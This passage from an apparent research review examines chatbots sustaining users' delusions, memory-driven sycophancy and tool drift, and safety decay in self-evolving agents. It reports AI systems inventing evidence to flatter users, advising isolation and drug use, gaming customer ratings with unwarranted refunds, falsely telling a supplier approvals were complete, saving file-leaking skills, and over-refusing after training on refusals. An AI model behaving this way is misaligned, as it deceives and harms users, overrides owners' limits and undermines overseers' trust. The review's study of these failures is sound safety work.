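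The chatbot's influence on itself shows how small effects accumulate. Suppose the user writes nothing delusional. The chatbot's baseline log-odds are −2.57, which corresponds to a probability of about 7%. After one delusional reply, z₂ is e^(−0.27), or 0.76, so the log-odds for the next reply are −2.57 + 1.25 × 0.76 = −1.62 and the probability is about 17%. Every further delusional reply adds another impulse before the earlier ones have faded. After three in a row the probability is 42%, and after a long unbroken run z₂ settles at

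e^(−0.27)/(1 − e^(−0.27)) = 3.23,

which gives log-odds of 1.46 and a probability of 81%.

Recovery is gradual as well. If the chatbot then writes one sensible reply, the probability that its next one is delusional is still 62%. It takes five sensible replies in a row to bring the probability down to 18%, about where it was after a single delusional reply. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend that safety tests check both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

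In the actual conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences on average. It raised the odds of a delusional reply at least 7.4-fold in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people tend to start a delusional exchange and the chatbot keeps it going. On average, chatbots also influenced users somewhat more than users influenced chatbots, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. One delusional message from a chatbot has less total effect than one from a user, but the chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did.

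### What the fitted model does not prove

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, Mehta and colleagues fitted a one-way model in which a user's messages depend only on the user's own history. The full model, which adds the chatbot-to-user path, fitted much better. The test statistic, twice the difference between the models' log-likelihoods, was 2,988. With three extra parameters, a value of about 8 would have been statistically significant.

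A chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, which is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment. The size of the test statistic mostly reflects the number of messages, since even a weak relationship becomes highly significant in a sample of 390,000.

A more specific problem is that Mehta and colleagues treat the judge's labels as correct in the model. The majority of human raters disagreed with about a third of the judge's decisions to flag a user's message as delusional, and the judge missed a fifth of the user messages that the majority considered delusional. If the judge misses a user's delusional message but correctly flags the chatbot's enthusiastic reply, and the user then continues with the same idea, the reply seems to have caused a delusion that was already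 there. The judge was also given the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to label an ambiguous answer from the user as delusional.

The chatbot's estimated influence on itself may partly reflect the subject of the conversation. The statistical model has a separate baseline for each person but not for each conversation. If someone discusses recipes on Monday and the chatbot's awakening on Tuesday, Tuesday's delusional replies will cluster together even if none of them causes the next, and the model would count this clustering as self-influence. The *DelusionEval* experiment with longer histories offers some support for a real effect, though it didn't isolate the effect of the chatbot's own replies.

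The estimates are also of little use for studying change over months, because the model resets all influence to zero when a new conversation begins and keeps each person's baseline constant. It could not directly represent a user who became steadily more convinced from March to June. The model describes how a delusion persists within a conversation, and its estimates come from people who had severe delusional episodes. The numbers may be quite different for other users.

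### How a rational user can be misled

The loop can form even when the user is not gullible. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe and starts out believing there is a 50% chance that they are. In the model, vaccines are safe.

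In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion chosen at random according to their current belief. For example, a user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe has a 70% chance of saying so. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. In an impartial reply it reports one of them at random, while in a sycophantic reply it supports whatever the user has just said, inventing evidence if necessary. The share of sycophantic replies is π, and the user assumes that it is zero.

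Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood, which happens once the reports for it outnumber the reports against it by 12. The chance of a spiral is below 1% with an impartial chatbot and about 50% with one that is always sycophantic, because the sycophantic chatbot confirms whichever opinion the user happens to voice early on. In their simulations of 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, spirals were significantly more common even at π = 0.1 than with an impartial chatbot.

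Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence only partly helps, because it can still choose which truths to report. Both pieces of evidence point towards the truth in 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, a sycophantic chatbot can report a true headline that supports a user who has just said vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would report such a headline in only 40% of rounds.

Warning the user also helps. In a study by Chandra and colleagues, the user knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to work out during the conversation how often it was being sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, though they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when the rate of sycophancy (π) was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the sycophancy was so obvious that the user learned to discount it. A chatbot limited to true statements misled warned users more than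 one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

The claim about "ideal" users needs some qualification. The unwarned user reasons perfectly, but from a false assumption about the chatbot. Probability theory caps the warned user's chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood at 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy that the user considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase matters when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. That is true, but the result for the warned user is still about rare cases.

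The user in the model also has no other source of information, such as a doctor or a sceptical friend. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which analyses delusional spirals with methods from physics, finds that outside evidence can reverse a false belief if it is strong enough to overcome the chatbot's feedback. Isolation may be dangerous partly because it cuts users off from such evidence.

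The Bayesian model from Chandra and colleagues also leaves out the path that Mehta and colleagues found to be the strongest, the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier statements. In the model, a sycophantic reply depends on the user's latest opinion instead. Developers should train chatbots to disagree with users more readily if sycophancy is the main cause, and to retract their own earlier statements if self-consistency is, though a chatbot could easily need both kinds of training.

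Some evidence from human participants suggests that selective confirmation misleads people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. GPT-5.1 then supplied two more sequences. When the sequences came from a random list that fitted the rule, 29.5% of participants discovered it. When GPT-5.1 had no instructions about which sequences to choose, 5.9% did, yet participants became more confident.

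Flattery by itself seems to have mattered less than the choice of evidence. Among participants whose chatbot was told to praise them enthusiastically, 11.8% discovered the rule, more than with the ordinary chatbot. The task took about five minutes and participants had no personal stake in the answer, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that it can produce a delusion.

### Whether these users would have become deluded anyway

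People with psychosis have long believed that radio or television was sending them messages, and few psychiatrists would say that radio causes psychosis. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that "AI psychosis" continues this pattern and is a new form of a familiar illness. They accept that chatbots could change the risk, because a book or a film cannot respond. Causation may also run in both directions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities and pattern of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements.

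Individual cases rarely show whether a chatbot caused a person's delusion. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine, a drug that can itself cause psychotic symptoms. Augustin and colleagues cite a patient who relapsed after returning to a chatbot but who had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication. They conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and they point out that nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively without becoming ill.

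Medical records provide a less selective sample. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a study by Zachary Bergson and colleagues of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. In 64% of these cases, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, and in 21% it was the object of the delusion. It rarely seemed to have triggered new symptoms.

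Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot, which fits Carlbring and Andersson's view that AI can become part of a delusion as radio did. But 61% of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those 28. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are looking for explanations of confusing new experiences.

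Of the 28 chatbot-linked cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. This timing may also point to a role for sycophancy, but chatbot use was growing quickly over the same period, and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about it. The total is probably too low because the researchers could count a case only if the medical record mentioned a chatbot. Their method of classifying the chatbot's role also had no clinical validation.

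The Vanderbilt records are therefore stronger evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis than that they create it in healthy people. Worsening it would still be a serious harm. Mehta and colleagues note that mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and that clinical delusions differ from them mainly in how strongly people believe them, how much they think about them and how much distress they cause. Without a chatbot, someone might have had the same strange idea but never left their family over it.

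## What stored memories of a user do to a model's answers and actions

Starting a new conversation clears a chatbot's context, including any false beliefs that the user and the chatbot built up in the old one. In products with memory, this reset is only partial, because they carry information about the user into later sessions. One misleading sentence in memory can then influence replies for months, even on unrelated subjects.

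### How a product remembers a user

A memory system first extracts short statements from a conversation, such as "the user is vegetarian". ChatGPT can do this at every turn, and Claude does it at the end of a session, according to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *PersistBench*. The system adds each statement to a store, where it may merge with older ones or replace them. When the user starts a new session, many products put all the stored memories into the model's instructions. Others search the store for memories that resemble the user's question and insert only those. The model processes the memories like any other text in its context.

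Extraction can keep a user's mistake and lose the correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer tested this in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated short conversations in which a user states a misconception, ran them through three commercial memory systems, and then asked a model a related question. For questions the model answers correctly without any history, they counted how often it switched to the answer that fits the user's misconception.

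On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it could read the whole conversation and in 41.2% when it received only the memories from a system called Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

Mem0 extracts mainly what the user says. On the moral dilemmas, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user accepted the criticism. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the extracted statements with a similarly compressed summary of both sides of the conversation, the rate fell from 41.0% to 12.8% and recall of facts did not suffer. The main problem therefore seems to be what the system selects, not how little it keeps. However, the conversations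 had at most four turns per speaker, and the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they might work less well after months of use.

### How errors grow when a system rewrites its memories

Memory systems also rewrite what they have stored, to save space or to include something new, and repeated rewriting can distort it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. The first summary says the user likes spicy food, and a later one says the user loves very spicy food. Eventually the assistant recommends ghost pepper wings. Each version is close to the one before, but the system no longer compares it with what the user said.

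Lam and colleagues argue that if a system adds an error of at most ε each time it rewrites its memory, the total error can reach Tε after T rewrites. If the system checks its memory against the original conversations every N rewrites, the total stays at or below about Nε. With a check after every fifth rewrite, the limit after 100 rewrites would be about 5ε instead of 100ε. This assumes that each check removes nearly all of the error, and it requires the provider to keep the original conversations.

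The spicy food example is hypothetical, but Liu and Zhao (2026) measured similar changes in *Memory Is a Derivation*. They had language models extract memories from long conversations and then rewrite those memories several times. With Google's Gemma, 8.4% of memories had the wrong timing after extraction, and 69.7% did by the fourth round. The share that confused planned, uncertain and actual events rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Alibaba's Qwen, both error rates exceeded 90%. One memory from an existing dataset described a woman as actively building a sports academy, when she had only hoped to found one.

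If every round had added timing errors at the same rate as the first extraction, about 36% of Gemma's memories would have been wrong after four rewrites. The actual increase was larger, perhaps because models lose more details when they merge several memories. But Liu and Zhao caution that the set of memories and the instructions to the model also changed between rounds, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. They did not measure whether preferences became stronger. A rewrite can also make a preference vaguer. *MemFail* (2026) gives the example of "sushi" becoming "Asian food". *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that rewriting can also damage the lessons that agents store from their own tasks.

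### Agreeing with users and mirroring their views

Even an accurate memory can make a model more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these histories to five models, either in full or condensed into a memory profile.

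They first measured how readily the models agree with a user. They took ten Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which forum readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and asked each model for advice as if the student were the writer. A model judge, which agreed with human raters 81.5% of the time, counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies without any context, and the change in percentage points when the model received the student's history or profile.

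| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini sided with the user in roughly 75% of replies. The regression estimates the effect of memory for students who were neither men nor liberals, and there were only eight of them. The effect did not differ by a statistically significant amount for other students, but a study of 38 people could easily miss such a difference.

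The profile may have had more effect than the full history because it came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues did not test that instruction without a profile, so their results don't show how much of the 45 points comes from the memories. They also used a simple method to build the profiles, and commercial products may do it differently. Some of the effect of a long history has nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations from a public dataset increased agreement by 9 points in Gemini and 15 points in Llama.

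Jain and colleagues separately measured whether models mirror a user's political views. Two of the models explained ten policy topics with and without each student's history, and the students rated on a four-point scale how well each explanation matched their own views. The history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, ratings were higher than when it could infer nothing, by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Unlike flattery, mirroring requires information about the user's views. Testing whether flattery or mirroring changes users would require trials in which people use personalised assistants for weeks.

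The effect persists in later tests, despite the result for GPT-5.1, the newest model in the study, but the size of the effect varies greatly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports sycophancy rates for twelve models, apparently without and with a user profile. On medium-stakes questions, the rate rises from 26.7% to 37.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 6.3% to 8.9% for GPT-5.2, and from 0.2% to 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

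GPT-5.2 did much worse in *PersistBench*, failing 59% of 200 cases in which a stored belief could bias the answer to a neutral question. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 87.5%. Pulipaka and colleagues had searched for cases that make models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any of three replies was sycophantic. If the three replies were independent, a failure rate of 26% per reply would produce GPT-5.2's 59%. These tests can show that memory makes a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

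### When a private preference changes an agent's actions

Memory can do more damage when a model acts on the user's behalf. Agents call tools, which are programs that might send a payment or merge two databases, and choose the settings for each call. Users seldom check these settings. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored personal preferences affect the settings agents choose. In one scenario, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue for a user who likes to skim novels. It chooses a "quick" check of the data when the task calls for a "comprehensive" one.

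The researchers built 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five traits, such as impatience or thrift, and seven professional fields, such as healthcare or finance. Each model did every task without memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed the trait in the user's private life. The degradation rate is the share of a tool's critical settings that are worse than they were without memories.

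Across eight models, the rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones, so the presence of memories alone does not explain the drift. The drift also occurred when three widely used memory systems selected what to store and retrieve. These systems often dropped the private context, so a preference for cheap holidays could become a general preference for cheap options.

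These are worst-case results, because a language model revised the scenarios over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift but GPT-5.4 kept 41%.

Real tools have similar weaknesses. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 publicly listed tools as susceptible. The researchers then tried to cause drift in copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one simulated case, the agent made a code repository public even though US health privacy law applied to it.

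Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories reduced GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its rate of 0.07 with neutral memories. An experiment on Llama 3.3 70B may explain why the instruction doesn't work better. The trait memories shifted the model's activations in the same direction as an explicit order to act on the trait, such as always choosing the cheapest option. When the activations were shifted back, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases that it had gotten wrong. The model seems to treat a fact about the user as a command, which then conflicts with the instruction to ignore irrelevant memories.

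Warning a model about misusing memories can also make memory less useful. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a model to use memories only when appropriate. It became better at following evidence that contradicted a memory, but its performance fell by 13% to 21% on tasks where it should have used what it knew about the user. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made its answers worse.

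A relevance filter removes memories it judges irrelevant before the model reads them. Dabas and colleagues tried one from *OP-Bench* (2026), and it removed every trait memory from their scenarios, which was easy because those memories had nothing to do with the tasks. In 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. For example, a memory that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics matters for a meal plan because it implies vegetarianism, but its wording has little in common with the request.

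Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a filter that keeps only memories close enough in meaning to the question. A strict threshold reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

### Carrying warning signs from one conversation to the next

Memory can also make a chatbot safer. Someone might describe a violent grudge on Monday and ask on Thursday how to find a person's home address. Without memory, the chatbot would have no record of the grudge when it answered the second message. For such cases, OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

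In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI announced the summaries in May 2026, along with the changes that improved replies within single long conversations.

OpenAI does not publish the starting rates for these tests either, but because no rate can exceed 100%, a 52% improvement means that at most 66% of replies in that test were safe before the change. The share after the change is unknown. The tests also used deliberately difficult cases, so they cannot show how many dangerous replies the summaries prevent in ordinary use.

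The number of false alarms is also unknown, and it could be large because real cases are rare. If the system caught all of the 0.15% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, but also wrote summaries for 1% of other users, it would write more than six mistaken summaries for every correct one. OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without summaries, but that comparison could easily miss harm to the few people whose summaries are wrong.

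In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that most summaries contain a trivial flaw, or that five in six are perfect and one in six gets the lowest score. Liu and Zhao's results suggest checking whether summaries confuse thoughts with plans, an error that could record a passing thought of suicide as an intention.

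This protection reduces privacy because the summaries record some of the most sensitive things a person can tell a chatbot, and a user who opens a new conversation may not expect them to carry over. A mistaken summary could also lead ChatGPT to refuse a crime novelist's harmless questions without the novelist knowing why. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how long the company keeps the summaries or whether users can read, correct or delete them. Keeping them longer would help ChatGPT recognise a user's decline over several months, but would also leave more time for a data breach or a court order to expose them.

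## How agents that learn from their own experience depart from their original behaviour

Besides facts about a user, a system can store lessons about how to do its job. A customer-service agent might record that customers who received refunds left good ratings, and then offer refunds to people who never asked for one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent stateful if it keeps information from one turn to the next, and self-evolving if it also updates parts of itself as it works, in ways that can affect later tasks. These updates can improve an agent without a new model, but the agent a company tested in January may behave differently in June as a result.

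### What an agent can change about itself

An agent can change its model's weights, its memory, its tools or its workflow (the series of steps it follows). *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested all four.

| What changes | What goes in | What the agent keeps | How a safe rule can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Practice tasks, often ones the model sets itself | Adjusted parameters | Training rewards solutions and never rewards a refusal |
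| Memory | Records of past tasks and their ratings | Lessons or examples to read before similar tasks | Examples of finished tasks outweigh the rule to check or refuse |
| Tools and skills | Code or a procedure that worked once | A program or written procedure for reuse | The tool lacks a check that the first task did not need |
| Workflow | Scores on practice tasks | A new series of steps | A step that picks the most complete answer discards refusals |

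Developers who use a commercial model through its provider usually can't retrain it. Their agents therefore tend to change through memory, instructions and tools (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026, *SEABENCH*).

To study changes in parameters, Shao and colleagues tested systems such as Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents programming problems and learns from trying to solve them. Every model in this part of the study was less safe after training itself. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers checked every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some of the Absolute-Zero models were base models, which have little safety training to lose, but Llama 3.1 70B, a trained assistant, also became less safe after a similar process.

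Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Without these notes, it refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. But the agent with notes was also told to use them to complete the task. Testing it with the same instruction but unrelated notes could show how much of the drop in refusals comes from the agent's experience.

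A program searched for a workflow that would score well on ordinary coding problems and settled on one that makes three attempts and picks one. With this workflow, the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the attempts were independent, all three would be refusals in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases. The drop is therefore about what one would expect if the last step picked a refusal only when all three attempts were refusals, even if the model itself became no more willing to write malicious code.

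Shao and colleagues tested how agents make and reuse tools by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive, and might write a tool to do it. It then had to unpack an archive that could contain a malicious file path. Across eight models, agents handled an average of 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, either because the tool was insecure or because they used it without a necessary check. This figure has no baseline, so we cannot tell how often agents would have made the same mistake without a stored tool. The researchers also offered agents 371 pieces of downloaded code with hidden malicious parts, and even the most careful model refused only 7.3% of them. This is a serious weakness, but it is not drift, because agents have it from their first day.

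### A collapse at round 60

Damage from memory can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both the customer and the agent. After each round, the simulated customer rated the agent, and the agent stored the rating. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten queries. Its behaviour was stable through round 50, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, between those two tests the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

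A test that ended at round 50 would have found five similar results and no sign of a problem. More queries at each check would not have helped, because the agent had not yet had the experience that changed it. If such an experience occurs on average once in 60 rounds, a ten-round test has only about a 15% chance of including it, and even a 100-round test would miss it about 19% of the time. Testers could instead put a rewarded mistake into the agent's memory and see what it does next.

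Shao and colleagues tested agents on 40 handwritten cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, giving each agent three examples of past successes and three of failures. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, compared with none when they had no memory.

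The handwritten cases show that a misleading record is enough to cause the problem, but not how often agents would acquire one. The 100-round simulation is weak evidence of how often, because it appears to be a single run and each check uses only ten queries, so one bad reply changes the result by 10 percentage points. For the simulated customer, the published instructions are to give a high rating only if the agent lies about a drone. That seems to belong to a sales scenario, so it is unclear how the customer in the refund simulation decided on its ratings. This matters because an agent will learn to misbehave if its customers reward misbehaviour.

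### Why harmless experience can make an agent less safe

An agent may become less safe even if it has only done harmless work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. Across seven models and three safety tests, agents with stored experience carried out more of the harmful requests than agents without it in all 21 comparisons.

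A longer context alone could in principle cause this. To rule that out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra descriptive instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in one of the web tests.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
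| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made little difference to safety. Zhao and colleagues think the experience matters because it consists of examples of completing tasks. A note on how to light a stove is harmless, but it can help an agent carry out a request to start a fire, and nothing in the notes shows the agent when to stop. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents even less safe.

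Some of the increase is a gain in competence. In 18% to 39% of the cases that changed from safe to unsafe in the household test, and up to 17% in the web test, the agent had previously failed to write its answer in a valid format. It had been safe only because it was incompetent, so it is misleading to describe these cases as lost caution, though the harm would still be real.

The failures rose sharply in the first steps and then stayed high. In the longest runs, of up to 800 steps, safety kept declining. Most of this effect, unlike the refund problem, would show up in a fairly short test if testers gave the agent some experience first.

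Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents whose past work included harmful tasks. For example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard procedure. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the one that leaks the files. The researchers ran 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7, through sequences of malicious and harmless tasks. They erased everything between tasks except the agent's saved skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm during harmless tasks in a new session.

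When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results, because Mao and colleagues finished with harmless requests and Zhao and colleagues with harmful ones. Ordinary experience seems to make an agent more willing to obey a harmful request without making it do much harm on a harmless one.

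### Separating an agent's own changes from chance

An agent's results vary from run to run, so it can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday without having learned anything. Suppose an agent fails each task 20% of the time, and a researcher runs it on the same ten tasks once before and once after a month of work. Even if the month had no effect, there is an 83% chance that at least one task will be passed before and failed after. A single new failure is therefore weak evidence that the agent's behaviour has drifted.

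To estimate the effect of accumulated changes, researchers need to run the same model on the same tasks with and without them, repeat this several times, and measure the difference in failure rates. They should also repeat the learning period, because the same work can lead an agent to write a harmful rule in one run and nothing in another.

Das and colleagues built SEABench around such pairs. It simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of its 48 sequences starts with five tasks during which the agent can rewrite its instructions, the way it handles memory, or its tools, depending on the sequence. Five safety tests follow, with further changes switched off. An unchanged copy of the agent takes the same tests.

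Agents can lose safeguards through the rules and tools they write. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote itself a rule to assume the standard limits on delegated authority when a task needed approval. It later drafted an email telling a supplier that the internal approvals were complete. Another agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, although it should have removed them by default.

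In the main results, the changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%). The unchanged agents failed none, because Das and colleagues had searched for tests that only the changed agents would fail. They started with tests that the unchanged agent passed, and a program then revised each one up to five times to find such a version.

Across all the versions that the program tried, changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and unchanged agents failed 833 (24.3%). Only the changed agent failed in 514 pairs of attempts, and only the unchanged one failed in 242. These two numbers should be about equal if the changes had no effect, so the difference is hard to explain by chance. The failure rates differed by about 8 percentage points, and most of the changed agents' failures would probably have occurred without the changes.

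Even 8 points may be too high for ordinary use, since the program was looking for versions that would make the changed agent fail. In some published tests, the user also nearly asks for the failure. In one, the user wants a message to a friend about being late for dinner and explicitly asks the assistant to include insurance numbers and bank details. xAI's Grok 4.3, which had earlier written itself a permanent rule to include such numbers in paperwork, complied, while its unchanged copy did not. But the agents had only five tasks in which to change, and months of work would give them many more opportunities.

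The changed agents also completed more tasks in the selected tests, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. A company that monitored only task completion would see an improvement.

### Agents that run for months

The experiments are short compared with months of service. Mao and colleagues used 21 tasks per sequence, and the longest runs by Zhao and colleagues had 800 steps. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) covers the equivalent of 3 to 18 months, but its figures are projections from a simulation, not observations of deployed agents. In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 50.6% in drifting systems and 87.3% in stable ones. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they cannot confirm that real agents decline in this way. Rath's stability index combines 12 measures, including answer length and tool choice, and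 compares them with an agent's first 20 interactions. On many of these measures, an agent that found a better way to work would also count as drifting.

A few real agents have run for months in public view. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked the agent into selling items at a loss, but by the end of the year it rarely had a losing week. However, staff had by then replaced the model twice, added tools and rewritten the instructions, and customers had grown tired of asking for discounts. The improvement therefore does not show how an agent left alone would have behaved.

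Project Vend revealed problems that a short test would probably miss. The staff added a second agent as chief executive to stop the first from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the number of refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", much like the conversations between copies of Claude that end in spiritual bliss. Stricter instructions eventually stopped this. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026.

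The AI Village, a project of the charity AI Digest, has run since April 2025. Models from several companies each have a computer and a memory, share a group chat, and work towards goals such as raising money for charity. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents add notes to their memory about every 40 actions and rewrite it when it gets too long. The memory carries over from one goal to the next.

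Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes one mistake in the agents' memory. The agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool that helps people check whether they qualify for benefits, and the charity politely declined. The agents recorded the reply as proof that the tool was useful and noted that future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million possible recipients.

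Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that agents developed habits over time that overrode their instructions. OpenAI's o3 kept abandoning its goals to work on spreadsheets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its memory with reports of software faults that were often its own misclicks, which led it to expect more faults. Tekofsky cautions that the Village has only one copy of each model, with one memory, so nobody can tell whether a habit comes from the model or from that copy's experience. Newer models did not show some of these habits, which suggests that the habits depend heavily on the model.

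For four months the Village also ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 with different software around it, and Binksmith's team noticed no major difference in competence. This is some evidence against large random divergence, though nobody designed the comparison to measure safety. A better test would give one model the same new tasks with its saved memory from different months, and with no memory. The Village has released more than a year of transcripts, which could help researchers build such a test.

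### Which remedies work

Simple instructions and additional safety training help but do not restore the original behaviour. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, refusals of malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. An instruction to consider safety when choosing between attempts raised refusals in the changed workflow only from 5.6% to 13.1%. For one model that had trained itself, additional safety training raised the share of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

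Agents can also learn from refusals. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks, and when it included refusals, the agents became much less likely to carry out harmful requests. But they also completed fewer harmless tasks, because they refused too readily.

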